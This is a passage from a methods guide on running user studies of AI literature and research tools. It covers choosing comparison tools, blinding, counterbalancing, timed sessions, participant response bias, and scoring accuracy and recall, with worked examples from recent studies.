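Researchers often use literature tools when they are new to a subject, so it makes sense to test the tools on unfamiliar topics. In *HiPaper*, Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with a tool that groups search results into topics, lets users collect papers, and answers questions about the collection. The 14 participants, all PhD students at one institution, rated their familiarity with a list of topics on a five-point scale. Each worked on two topics whose ratings differed by at least three points. They had up to 25 minutes per topic to identify three themes, choose two or three representative papers for each, and describe how the themes related.

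On the familiar topic, the students collected papers early and then moved on to comparing them, while on the unfamiliar one they kept going back to search for and collect more. They also rated HiPaper's help with search and discovery higher on the unfamiliar topic (5.36 out of 7 against 4.83). This was the only significant difference among five such ratings, so it could be due to chance, but it fits what some of them said in interviews. One student found the tool more helpful in the unfamiliar field because it gave an overview.

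Ratings of overall usefulness did not differ significantly between the unfamiliar topic (5.45) and the familiar one (5.29), and neither did ratings of trust in the AI features (5.24 and 5.04). The trust ratings are a little worrying because the students trusted the tool about as much in the new field, where they were much less able to spot a missing theme or a badly chosen paper. Jia and colleagues did not assess the quality of the finished reviews, so we don't know whether that trust was justified.

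Experts' ratings in an unfamiliar field can therefore show whether a tool helps people get started, but they are almost useless for finding errors. A team that wants to assess both should include familiar and unfamiliar topics, and score the output separately.

### What to compare the tool with

The comparison tool should normally be the one the expert would otherwise use, because the practical question is whether to switch. A literature tool that finds 60% of the relevant papers is a big improvement if the expert's current method finds 30%, but it is worse if that method finds 80%.

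Moussa and colleagues chose OpenAI Deep Research because it was the strongest and most popular system for the task when they ran the study. This is a good rule, but the result soon becomes outdated. The version they used ran on o4-mini, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since. Teams should use whatever is current when the sessions start, and report the exact version and date.

Kambhamettu and colleagues instead aimed to isolate the effect of LitPivot's main features, such as splitting an idea into parts and critiquing each part. Their chatbot used the same papers as LitPivot but lacked those features. This comparison gives developers the information they need, but it is weaker evidence for a researcher choosing between LitPivot and a commercial chatbot with web search.

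To choose the comparison tool, the team can ask in the screening survey which tool people used the last time they looked for papers on a new question. If most of them name the same one, the team can use that. If the answers vary, each participant can use their own usual tool, though the study then compares the new tool with a mixture of tools.

Jia and colleagues had no comparison tool. They argue that a fair comparison would be difficult because Google Scholar lacks HiPaper's AI features and because the results of a tool that relies on human decisions depend on who is using it. Neither reason is convincing. The purpose of comparing two tools is to see what difference their features make, and having each person use both tools would help account for differences between users.

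ResearchCube was tested without a comparison tool, so its usability scores don't show whether it was easier to use than an alternative. It displays research ideas as points in a three-dimensional space whose axes are trade-offs, such as theory-driven versus data-driven, and users drag an idea to a new position to have an LLM rewrite it. The 11 participants used it on their own topics for about 30 minutes, then filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. The average was 77.5, with individual scores from 45 to 100.

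That is above the commonly cited average of 68 for software in general, so most participants found ResearchCube reasonably easy to use. Ding and colleagues also conclude that tools of this kind offer "meaningful benefits" over chatbots, but nobody used a chatbot in the study. Their main evidence is a participant's comment that ResearchCube gave him a feeling of control that chatbots did not. The same participant said of asking a chatbot for research ideas, "I have never done that", and the table of prior AI use confirms that he doesn't use AI for this purpose. He was comparing ResearchCube with his idea of a chatbot, and his opinion would have been much more informative if he had used a real one for half an hour.

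### Blinding and counterbalancing

Blinding means that raters do not know which tool produced the output. It prevents them from favouring the new tool out of politeness or a famous one out of habit. It is easiest when participants judge text, because the team can remove names and logos and put all outputs in the same format.

Blinding can fail unnoticed, so Moussa and colleagues asked participants to guess which system they were evaluating. The 46 guesses had a correlation of −0.12 with the truth, which is not significantly different from zero, so it is unlikely that many participants could tell the systems apart. The Omakase study would have benefited from the same check. Its participants were nominally blind, but they had picked out the deep research sections themselves, and a short suggestion about their own project looks very different from a section of a long report.

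When the tools have different interfaces, participants will know which one they are using, but the team can still blind the people who judge the finished work, as Kambhamettu and colleagues did. However, their two raters had co-written the paper. They knew what LitPivot's suggestions looked like, and many of the ideas contained those suggestions word for word. The raters' agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.80 (where 1 is perfect) after about 140 minutes of discussion, but they could still have shared a bias, so outside raters would have been better.

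Counterbalancing means having half the participants start with one tool and half with the other. People get faster with practice and then get tired, so a tool that always comes second can look better or worse than it is. In the Agent Laboratory study, researchers worked on their own topic first and a preselected topic second. They found the tool easier to use on the preselected topic, but by then they had had more practice. Schmidgall and colleagues could have separated the effect of the topic from the effect of practice by reversing the order for half of the participants.

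In a small study, random order alone can leave some experts having seen only one system. Moussa and colleagues gave each expert four slots, two for each system, in a partly random order, but the experts submitted only 2.6 ideas each on average. If all possible orders were equally likely, an expert who stopped after two ideas had a one in three chance of having seen only one system. Alternating the systems would have avoided this.

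### A worked design for 12 researchers

Suppose a team has built a literature tool and can run two sessions with each of 12 participants. It recruits through the email lists of several university departments, requires participants to have published on the topic they will bring, and reserves four places for people who rarely use AI in their research. In the screening survey, most people say they last looked for papers with the same chatbot's deep research mode, so the team uses the current version of that mode as the comparison tool.

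Each participant works on one question from their own research and one on an unfamiliar topic. For the unfamiliar topic, the team prepares three standard questions and gives each participant one that they rate at least three points lower for familiarity than their own, as in the HiPaper study. No participant uses both tools on the same topic, because they would remember the papers from the first session.

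The team assigns people to the rows at random, as far as their familiarity with X, Y and Z allows. In each row, the first person gets X, the second gets Y and the third gets Z.

| Participants | First session | Second session | New tool's lead in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Known topic, new tool | Unfamiliar topic, chatbot | 1.2 |
| 4, 5, 6 | Known topic, chatbot | Unfamiliar topic, new tool | −0.2 |
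| 7, 8, 9 | Unfamiliar topic, new tool | Known topic, chatbot | −0.8 |
| 10, 11, 12 | Unfamiliar topic, chatbot | Known topic, new tool | 1.8 |

Each tool is used six times on a familiar topic and six times on an unfamiliar one, with six uses in each session. Each standard question is given to four people, two using each tool.

The last column shows why the team needs all four rows. Suppose the new tool adds 0.5 points to a rating, knowing the topic adds 1, and being used second adds 0.3. Participants 1 to 3 use the new tool in the first session, on the topic they know, so its lead over the chatbot in their ratings is 0.5 + 1 − 0.3, or 1.2 points. If everyone had followed that row, the team would have overestimated the tool's advantage by more than a factor of two. If everyone had followed the third row, the tool would have seemed worse than the chatbot. The average of the four rows is 0.5,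 which is the tool's real advantage.

If someone drops out, the team should put the replacement in the same row with the same standard question, or the effects will no longer cancel.

The design is much weaker at showing whether the new tool helps more on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. No participant uses both tools on the same kind of topic, so the team would have to compare six people with six others, and one generous rater could decide the result. Four sessions per person, with both tools on both kinds of topic, would solve this but take twice as long.

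## Running a timed session with researchers

A team usually has about an hour with each participant. The expert review of HumanStudyProgram is a good model for planning that hour, with a few changes.

HumanStudyProgram turns a published study of human behaviour into a computer program. An LLM reads the paper, extracts the materials, procedure and analysis, and flags anything missing, unclear or contradictory. A researcher corrects and approves this description. The program can then run the study on "silicon participants", LLMs that answer as if they were people. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) recommends HumanStudyProgram for understanding published studies and trying out new ones, but not as a replacement for human data.

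### A 70-minute timetable

Liu and colleagues recruited 12 social scientists who had a doctorate or were working towards one, and paid each $40. Each participant chose a study they knew well, in some cases their own. Participants shared their screens on a video call with an interviewer and a note-taker.

| Minutes | What the participant did | What the team recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | Sent in the paper and any supplementary files | How long the tool took to extract the study |
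| 0–10 | Discussed their background and followed a tutorial on a standard example | – |
| 10–30 | Compared the extracted study with the paper, corrected it and approved it | Screen, speech, notes, and the time from opening to approval |
| 30–50 | Set up silicon participants, ran the study and looked at the results | Models used, number of runs, number of silicon participants |
| 50–70 | Gave an interview, then filled in a seven-question survey | Answers and ratings |

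The switch at 30 minutes is an average. The quickest participant approved the extracted study after 10 to 15 minutes, and the slowest after 25 to 30. The slowest still had time to run the study three times, with 100 silicon participants each time, but can't have spent long on the results.

It would be better to give the survey before the interview. Liu and colleagues' interview guide included a question about how the tool could support the participant's work, and participants then rated the tool's value for their research in a survey. It is awkward to give a low rating after describing several uses to a friendly interviewer. In the TheoryOn study, participants criticised the interface in the individual survey but not in the final group session. The interviewer should leave the call, or at least stop watching the screen, while participants fill in the survey.

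### What the team observed and what participants felt

All 12 participants completed the whole workflow in their sessions. The tool flagged 98 issues for them to confirm, between 4 and 15 per study, and they took about 20 minutes on average to review and approve a study.

All 12 participants rated the tool's value for their research at 6 or 7 out of 7. Their median rating for ease of use was lower, at 5. They generally perceived the extraction as accurate, especially for variables, procedures and analyses.

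Liu and colleagues do not report an independent count of extraction errors or the number of corrections participants made. The 98 issues are items that the tool asked participants to check, and some were problems in the papers themselves. For example, one paper described one rating scale in its method section and used a different one in the experiment. The 98 exclude any mistakes the tool did not flag. One appendix compares four LLMs on 30 papers, but the researchers explicitly decline to rank their accuracy. They chose Gemini 3 Flash because its descriptions were the clearest and its cost was practical.

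The number of flagged issues may even be a misleading guide to accuracy. The study with the fewest, four, got the lowest rating for how well the extracted version matched the participant's understanding of it, 4 out of 7, while everyone else gave 6 or 7. One rating is weak evidence, but we would expect a low rating if the tool had left something out without flagging it. Participants also answered this question after correcting the extraction, so it is unclear whether they were rating the tool's version or their own.

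### Preparing the output in advance

HumanStudyProgram took 10 to 15 minutes to extract a study from a PDF alone, and 25 to 30 minutes when the participant had also sent supplementary files. Liu and colleagues ran all the extractions beforehand. This was sensible, because a 30-minute wait would have used up most of the hands-on time, but it left people's reactions to waiting untested. Someone using the tool on a new paper would need 30 to 60 minutes to get an approved study, and could spend most of that time waiting.

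Wei, Sutton and Carvalho (2026), in *Perspicacious*, also prepared their outputs in advance. Perspicacious is a platform for instructional designers, who plan courses and write test questions. It generates questions from a list of learning objectives and groups them by the knowledge or skill each one tests. Eight designers from the researchers' professional network had about 40 minutes to try both functions. A grouping job takes about 20 minutes to start, and the question generator was not yet connected to the platform, so participants uploaded real files to a working website but received the prepared results. This is a partial "Wizard-of-Oz" study, in which people or prepared material stand in for part of a system.

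Wei and colleagues told participants that parts of the system were simulated. They also state that their results describe the workflow and the designers' judgments of output quality, but not the finished platform's speed or reliability. Other teams that prepare output should include a similar statement.

The same limit applies to Wei and colleagues' usability score, which averaged 78.8 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale. They estimate that grouping the study's 64 questions would take 21 minutes on one server, 92% of it spent waiting for the server to start. A designer who had spent half the session waiting might have given a lower score. Wei and colleagues treat shortening this wait as a requirement for release.

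Preparing outputs before the session also lets the team rerun the tool until it produces a good one. To rule this out, the team should run the tool once on each participant's material, keep the result, and report any failures. It should also tell participants how long the run took and ask whether they would have waited.

Some jobs can run during the session. Five of Liu and colleagues' participants sent only a PDF, so the team could have started those extractions when the session began and had the output ready around the end of the tutorial.

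### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they notice, expect and decide as they work. Liu and colleagues told participants that there were no right or wrong answers and that the study was about the tool, not about them. When someone went quiet or did something puzzling, the interviewer asked neutral questions, such as "What are you noticing?" and "What did you expect to happen?"

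Thinking aloud can reveal problems that a rating would not. Gautam and Choi (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers use the commercial products Research Rabbit, which finds related papers through citations and similarity, and Elicit, which uses LLMs to summarise papers and extract information from them. The confident tone of the output made it harder for the researchers to tell which parts most needed checking, and developers could not have identified that cause from a low trust score alone.

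Thinking aloud distorts timing, because talking takes time and people who have to explain a decision may make it more carefully than usual. Liu and colleagues estimated review times from recordings of participants who were thinking aloud and answering follow-up questions, so their figure of 20 minutes is probably longer than the same people would have needed in silence, though nobody measured by how much. But the participants already knew the studies, and an unfamiliar paper would take longer to check.

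A team that wants usable times should therefore include a silent task. For a literature tool, a 70-minute session could run like this:

- 0–10: tutorial on a standard example
- 10–30: first research question, thinking aloud
- 30–50: second research question, in silence and timed
- 50–55: survey, with the moderator off the call
- 55–70: interview, using the recording to ask about moments in the silent task.

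The think-aloud task comes first so that participants have some practice before the timed one. If the study compares two tools, both need the same timetable.

### How the moderator may help

Liu and colleagues' interviewers explained how the interface worked when participants asked, but left decisions to them, which is a good rule. If a participant asks where to change the sample size, the moderator can tell them. If the participant asks whether the extracted sample size is correct, the moderator should ask how they would check it when working alone.

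The team also needs to report the help it gave. Wei and colleagues write that all eight designers completed both tasks, but one designer's dashboard did not update before time ran out, and the facilitator handed over the prepared output. That would not count as completing the task at work, so seven out of eight is a fairer figure. Another designer's file was in a format that the platform did not accept, and the designer solved the problem by exporting it to a different one, which does count as completing the task.

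A simple way to report completion is to count separately the people who finished without help, those who finished after an explanation, those who finished only because the moderator did a step for them, and those who did not finish.

### What to log

A recording and a note-taker are enough for most of the log, and the software can record the rest:

- the start and end of each step, including waiting
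- every prompt or piece of help from the moderator
- every change the participant makes to the output, with the text before and after
- which of the tool's suggestions they accept, edit or reject
- whether they open the source before accepting something
- crashes, failed runs and repeated runs
- the exact model and version.

Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) show in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* how informative such a log can be. Their tool, UnexpectedParrots, gives a draft survey to 50 simulated people and uses the reasoning the LLM produces before each answer to find problems with the questions. Twelve experienced researchers from universities and industry tried it on their own study designs, in sessions that mostly lasted one to two and a half hours.

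The tool made 521 criticisms of the researchers' designs, and the researchers reviewed 440. They lowered the tool's severity rating for 199 and raised it for 51. The log therefore shows that these experts often disagreed with the tool, usually because they thought its severity ratings were too high. Liu and colleagues could have made a similar count from their recordings, and it would have been more informative than the number of issues the tool flagged.

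Nine of the 11 people who answered the final survey found UnexpectedParrots at least moderately useful. Only four thought they had spent less time than they would have reviewing the study on their own, and five thought they had spent more, although the paper's abstract describes the tool as time-saving.

### When experts doubt the evidence but like the advice

UnexpectedParrots shows the simulated people's reasoning next to each criticism. Researchers who study Americans generally found this reasoning plausible, but some who study people in India and Ethiopia did not. One said the simulated Indians were "a very 1980s archetype". Another, who surveys women in Ethiopia, found assumptions in the reasoning that were not true where she works.

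Researchers who doubted the simulated people still valued the criticisms. The researcher who complained about the archetype said she was losing trust in the model, but she still rated the tool very useful. Another gave the same rating even though she considered the simulated people fictitious and mostly ignored their reasoning.

Researchers can check a criticism of their own survey by rereading the question. In the Ethiopian survey, for example, people who said they owned no phone were then asked whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. This is a mistake whether or not the simulated people are realistic. The researcher had already found and fixed similar problems during her fieldwork, which is much better evidence for the tool than her rating. However, Hazra and colleagues do not report how many of the fieldwork problems the tool missed.

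Literature tools often give a reason for recommending a paper. Researchers may like the paper but reject the reason, so the survey should ask about each separately.

### Participants' wish to please

Hazra and colleagues moderated their own sessions. In Liu and colleagues' study, two participants called HumanStudyProgram "your toolkit" when speaking to the interviewer. People may be kinder about a tool when they think they are talking to its developer. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal what a researcher hopes for.

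Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this effect through 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India (*"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, 2012). In their first experiment, an interviewer showed 200 men the same 21-second music video on two identical phones. She said one phone used her new video player, then asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same. The order of the phones was random.

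Fifty of the men were students at an elite scientific institute and 50 were auto rickshaw drivers. The two interviewers were graduate students. One was from Bangalore, and the other was a white foreigner who needed a translator to talk to the drivers.

| Interviewer and participants | Preferred her video | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign interviewer, drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 |
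| Local interviewer, drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Foreign interviewer, students | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Local interviewer, students | 24 | 14 | 12 |

Overall, 103 men preferred the interviewer's video and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. With the foreign interviewer and the drivers, the ratio was 5 to 1.

In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video obviously worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer did not link herself to either video, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad one. When the foreign interviewer said the bad one was hers, 27 preferred it and 19 preferred the good one. Among students, the number who preferred the bad video rose from 1 to 10 out of 50.

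Testing a research tool on academics is most like the local interviewer's conversations with the students, because the interviewer and students had similar education and status. Those conversations showed the smallest bias, 1.7 to 1, which was not statistically significant on its own. Experts who use a tool on their own materials for an hour also have much more evidence to judge it by than someone who watches a short video twice, so the bias in their ratings is probably smaller than the headline figures.

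The students were less biased when the videos visibly differed, but errors in LLM output are often hard to see. Participants can also give detailed reasons for a biased preference. One student said the interviewer's video player had a better frame rate and less blur, although the two videos were identical. Dell and colleagues think participants believed what they said.

Measuring performance only partly solves the problem. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) reports that people typed better when they believed they were testing a research-based keyboard.

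Ideally, a moderator from outside the development team runs the session, calls the tools A and B, and doesn't say who made them. If the developers have to run it, they can at least avoid phrases like "our new tool". They should also follow Dell and colleagues' advice to ask for facts more than opinions. For example, "Which of these papers will you read this week?" is a better question than "Did you find this useful?"

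Polite participants still voice some criticism. Two of Liu and colleagues' participants told the interviewer there was too much information to review, and two had difficulty setting up the silicon participants. Specific complaints like these are more trustworthy than high ratings because participants had no reason to invent them.

### What one short session misses

A single session mostly measures how researchers cope with a tool they have just started using. The researchers who struggled to set up the silicon participants might find it easy by their third study, or might have given up by then.

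A second session is informative only if the tool stays the same. All five of Hazra and colleagues' participants who returned for another round thought the criticisms had improved. But the team had redesigned the interface between sessions to show suggested fixes next to the criticisms, so the improvement could have come from the redesign, from practice, or from the revised surveys. Repeated use did bring out a new complaint from one participant, who said that revising and retesting seemed "unending".

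People can also rate a tool more highly because they think it is new. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) had 48 people compare pairs of tools that worked identically but had different colours and fonts, with one labelled "old" and the other "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" tool, depending on the type of tool, and ratings of the "new" search engine were up to 7.1% higher. The experiment tested the effect of a label and did not follow people until the novelty wore off, but it is a good reason not to tell participants which tool is new. Only use over weeks or months can show whether participants still like a tool once they are used to it.

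The most serious limitation of a timed session is that it can miss rare failures. Suppose a tool badly misreads one paper in 50. If 12 participants each bring one paper, there is a 78% chance (0.98^12) that none of them encounters the failure. A researcher who uses the same tool on 100 papers has an 87% chance of encountering it at least once, and may not notice when it happens.

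## Measuring accuracy on the participants' own materials

When experts use a tool on their own research questions, the team gets most of what it needs to measure accuracy: real output, the papers it drew on, and someone who knows the literature. Most of the extra work happens outside the session. The participant writes down beforehand what a good answer should contain, and two people later score a random sample of the tool's output.

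### What a usefulness rating hides

VERA is a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas built for staff who decide whether to deploy an LLM. It shows the model's results on public tests of qualities such as privacy and toxicity, so staff don't have to read the raw test files. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to answer six factual questions about a completed set of tests using the raw files, and then six matching questions using the dashboard. The software checked each answer against a key without showing participants whether they were right.

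| Question | Correct from raw files (of 10) | Correct with VERA (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a requirement by weakness | 3 | 8 |
| Read the score of a named requirement | 6 | 8 |
| Trace a score to the tests behind it | 5 | 8 |
| Count the tests that ran | 7 | 3 |
| Count the requirements in each score band | 1 | 9 |
| Find one of the model's raw answers | 5 | 6 |
| Total (of 60) | 27 | 42 |

Nine of the ten participants also rated VERA's usefulness, at 4.36 out of 5 on average. The rating doesn't show that participants got 15 more answers right with the dashboard, or that they still got 18 out of 60 wrong, and they knew neither result when they gave it. It also doesn't show that they did worse with VERA on one question. VERA groups the tests by requirement while the raw log lists them line by line, which probably explains the drop, though with only ten people it could be due to chance.

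Participants can even misjudge a task they have just attempted. They gave an average of 4.11 out of 5 to a statement that they could launch a set of tests on their own, but only five of the nine who had tried had succeeded.

The table measures assisted performance rather than output accuracy, because the raw files and the dashboard contained the same facts. The size of the gain is uncertain. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may have improved their dashboard results. Eight of the ten also answered the same set of questions with the dashboard, and that set may have been easier. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, not the compliance staff VERA is for.

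### Asking users whether the output was accurate

Some studies ask participants to rate accuracy in a survey. *Idea Traces* (Snyder and Heer, 2026) tested a tool that uses an LLM to find ideas that papers share and to show how later papers changed them. Ten PhD students rated the statement "The information gained through my exploration was accurate" at 5.9 out of 7 on average. But they had just spent 20 minutes exploring the literature around a paper that none of them had read before, so the rating measures how accurate the information seemed to people who were in a poor position to judge it.

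Snyder and Heer had taken a better measure earlier in the same session. Each participant rated the accuracy of 11 randomly sampled ideas that the tool had extracted from a paper they had read closely. They could consult the supporting passages and the full paper. Participants gave 81% of the ideas at least 5 out of 7, and 69% at least 6.

A seven-point scale is still too lenient a measure of accuracy. One participant rated an idea 5 for accuracy while explaining that it "should show the opposite", and that idea counts towards the 81%. A yes-or-no question, such as "Is this true of both papers?", would have required him to say whether the idea was correct.

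*ACL Ready* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2024) reports only users' opinions. The tool, now called ConfReady, drafts answers to a checklist that authors submit with papers to computational linguistics conferences. One question is whether the paper discusses the risks of the work. Thirteen evaluators each compared the tool's 18 answers for one paper with the authors' own answers. Twelve (92%) found the tool useful, and ten (77%) agreed that it provided the information they expected. The 77% is a share of users, so the share of correct answers could be much higher or lower.

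Galarnyk and colleagues judged an accuracy comparison infeasible because the tool often read a version of the paper that differed from the published one. This is a real problem, but they could have worked around it by having the evaluators mark each of the 234 pairs of answers they saw (13 × 18) as matching, conflicting, or impossible to compare because the text had changed.

The team measured accuracy a year later. In *ConfReady* (2025), which tested several LLMs on 93 papers, the models' answers matched the authors' own in 73% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and how it processed the paper.

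### Fixing the answer key first

The participant should finish the answer key before anyone sees the tool's output, because people tend to adopt plausible suggestions. *The LLM Effect* (2024) compared expert annotators who labelled transcripts with and without an LLM's suggestions. Their labels agreed with the LLM's 43.9% of the time when they worked without suggestions and 71.5% of the time when they saw them. Using the labels made with suggestions as the answer key would therefore make the LLM appear far more accurate than using the labels made without them.

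Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found the same effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who sorted quotations from community discussions by theme. The LLM's suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and using their labels as the answer key significantly raised the LLM's measured performance. That task often had more than one defensible answer, so the effect is probably smaller when an expert looks up a trial's sample size. Deciding whether a paper is relevant, however, also takes judgment.

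The form of the key depends on the tool:

- For a tool that extracts data, it can be a table that the participant has already filled in by hand for a review.
- For a search tool, it can be the list of papers they have judged relevant to their question.
- For a tool that summarises papers, it can be the main points of a paper they know well.

Snyder and Heer asked each participant to write down three to six key ideas from a paper they knew before seeing any output. For each idea, participants then picked the closest extracted ideas and rated how well these captured it. They rated coverage at least 5 out of 7 for 74% of their ideas, but at least 6 for only 52%. This is a rough measure of recall, and it revealed gaps that asking about accuracy would have missed.

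Unpublished materials also avoid a problem with published reviews, which an LLM may have seen in training and a tool with web search can look up. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) examined 29 studies of LLMs that screen papers for systematic reviews. Of those that reused completed reviews, only one reported choosing reviews published after the release of the LLM it tested.

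The participant's own answers can also be wrong. Galarnyk and colleagues collected 1,975 conference papers for their dataset and found that 34 had no checklist, 114 had a blank one, and 23 had "yes" for every question. They filtered out cases like these, but the remaining checklists could still contain careless answers.

When the output conflicts with the answer key, the scorers should go back to the source and record which was wrong. They should do the same for a random sample of cases where the two agree. Otherwise they will correct the key only when doing so raises the tool's score, and will never find the cases where both give the same wrong answer.

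### Splitting the output into claims and sampling them

A checkable claim is a statement that a scorer can mark right or wrong on its own. Suppose a tool writes, "A randomised trial of 240 nurses found that an eight-week course reduced burnout." This sentence contains five claims: the trial was randomised, it had 240 participants, they were nurses, the course lasted eight weeks, and burnout fell. Four of the five would be correct if the trial actually had 204 participants, or if burnout actually rose, but the second error would make the sentence dangerously misleading. Scorers should therefore also mark which errors would change a reader's conclusion.

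Scorers often disagree about statements that contain several claims. One question on the conference checklist is whether the authors reported the number of parameters in their models, the computing budget and the hardware. Galarnyk and colleagues found that LLMs often answered "no" unless the paper gave all three, while authors tended to answer "yes" and cite a section. The LLMs had their lowest accuracy on this question. Splitting it into three questions would have shown how much of the disagreement was about facts.

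A long report might contain 200 claims, so reports for 12 participants would contain 2,400. Snyder and Heer gave participants 30 minutes to rate 11 ideas, nearly three minutes each. At that speed, each scorer would need about 110 hours to check all the claims. Checking only 20 per participant would take about 11 hours.

The team should number the claims and select a sample with a random number generator, because participants would pick claims that interested them or looked suspicious, and developers might pick ones they were proud of. Snyder and Heer sampled at random within categories such as problems, methods and findings, which ensures that rare categories are represented. A team that deliberately samples more of one category, such as numbers, should report that category's accuracy separately.

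### Scoring the claims blind

Two people who know the subject should score every sampled claim with the source open. They should not be developers or participants, and they should not know how useful the participant found the tool or, in a comparison, which tool produced the claim. A scorer who knows that an expert rated the output 7 out of 7 for usefulness may give doubtful claims the benefit of the doubt. Accuracy and usefulness would then seem to agree only because the rating had influenced the scoring.

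The scorers need written rules before they start, including rules for claims that are partly right or that the cited paper neither supports nor contradicts. For example, one VERA question required participants to copy out one of the model's raw answers and tick a box to confirm it. Quériaux and colleagues checked the copied text by hand and accepted 11 genuine excerpts without the tick. Requiring the tick would have lowered the totals from 27 and 42 to 22 and 36. The improvement is about the same under both rules, but a team that chooses a rule after seeing the totals can choose the one that makes the results look better.

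Each scorer should finish alone before they discuss the claims. They can then go through their disagreements together, and a third person can decide any that remain. The team should report how often the two scorers agreed at first. Suppose they agree that 204 of 240 claims are correct and 18 are wrong, but disagree about the other 18. Accuracy is then between 85% and 92.5%, depending on how they settle the disputed claims. If they decide that 12 of those are correct, accuracy is 90%.

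The usual formula would give a margin of error of about four percentage points, but it assumes that each claim is an independent test. A tool that misreads one paper may get every claim about that paper wrong, so the real margin is wider. For the same reason, Madeyski and colleagues advise against using such formulas for samples of abstracts.

### A separate key for missing papers

Scoring the claims in the tool's output cannot reveal relevant papers that the tool missed. To measure recall, the team needs a list of relevant papers compiled without the tool.

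Suppose an expert lists 40 papers relevant to her question. The tool returns 25 papers, and 20 of them are on her list. Precision is 20/25, or 80%, and recall is 20/40, or 50%.

The other five papers count as errors, but some may be relevant papers that the expert missed. If the scorers find that three of them are relevant, precision rises to 23/25, or 92%. Adding those three to the key would also raise recall to 23/43, or 53%, but it would bias recall in the tool's favor, because the key would gain only papers the tool found and would still lack any relevant papers that both the expert and the tool missed.

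The original 50% is a better estimate of recall. The expert's list is in effect a sample of the relevant literature, and the tool found half of it, so it probably found about half of everything relevant. Its 23 relevant papers would then be half of a total of about 46, including three that neither the expert nor the tool found. This assumes that the papers the expert knows are no easier for the tool to find than the others. But both are more likely to find famous papers, so the tool's true recall is probably a little below 50%.

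The same figures show why a tool with low recall can still be useful. The expert already had about 40 of the 46 papers, or 87%, and the tool's three additions raised her total to 43, or 93%. She could reasonably rate the tool highly for those additions, but anyone who relied on the tool alone would miss half of the papers.

The expert should not be the only judge of the five extra papers, because she knows the tool recommended them. The team can mix them with papers from an ordinary keyword search that are also not on her list, hide where each paper came from, and have the two scorers judge them all. If the study compares two tools, the scorers should judge both tools' extra papers together.

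A list that the expert writes from memory will consist mostly of well-known papers, so it is better to use the papers she has already selected for a review in progress. Even this list will be incomplete, and Madeyski and colleagues point out that we lack good information on how many relevant papers two competent people miss when they screen the literature.

### Why plain accuracy misleads when few papers are relevant

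Some tools screen papers for a systematic review by deciding whether to include or exclude each one. When few papers are relevant, the share of correct decisions can be a misleading measure of accuracy, because a tool can score very well by excluding almost everything.

Madeyski and colleagues give an example from a review with about 4,500 candidate papers, of which 172 were relevant. The LLM gemma:7b excluded all 4,496 papers it classified. This was correct for 4,324 of them, so its accuracy was 96.2%, although it found none of the relevant papers. Another model, llama3.1:8b, found 82 of the 172 but had a lower accuracy, 91.8%, because it also included 281 irrelevant papers.

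They found a similar pattern in a software engineering review with 9,695 candidate papers, of which 515 were relevant.

| Model | Accuracy | Relevant papers missed | Irrelevant papers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 326 (63%) | 213 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 226 (44%) | 331 |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 30 (6%) | 1,743 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21.5% | 10 (2%) | 7,598 |
| Ministral 8B | 5.3% | 0 (0%) | 9,180 |

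These models are all out of date, but accuracy has the same problem as a measure of newer ones. It gives equal weight to missing a relevant paper and including an irrelevant one, though an irrelevant paper takes a reviewer perhaps a minute to deal with. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o kept 296 more relevant papers and 1,530 more irrelevant ones. That is about five extra abstracts to read for each additional relevant paper, which most reviewers would gladly accept. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 nano would keep another 20 relevant papers, but reviewers would have to read nearly 300 extra abstracts for each one.

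Madeyski and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of error in a weighted version of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). This measures how closely the tool's decisions match the right ones, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of relevant papers the tool included, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of irrelevant papers it excluded, and FP is the number it included. The weighted version multiplies TP and FN by a number such as 10 before applying the formula. On the software engineering review, GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than GPT-4o on the ordinary MCC (0.48 against 0.40), although it missed 44% of the relevant papers. GPT-4o scored higher on the weighted version (0.72 against 0.60).

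Madeyski and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent reason for the weight of 10. For a study with a dozen experts, it seems simpler to report how many relevant papers the tool missed and how many irrelevant ones it included, so that readers can weigh the two. If the tool fails to classify a paper, the team should count it as included, because a person will have to read it.

Relevant papers are rare, which is also a good reason to build the recall key from the expert's list. A random sample of 200 papers from the software engineering review would contain only about 11 relevant ones, so missing one would lower recall by about nine percentage points. The team would have to label about 750 randomly sampled papers to find 40 relevant ones.

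### Planted errors

To test whether participants notice mistakes, the team plants errors in output it has already checked. It changes some of the claims and counts how many of the changes participants flag.

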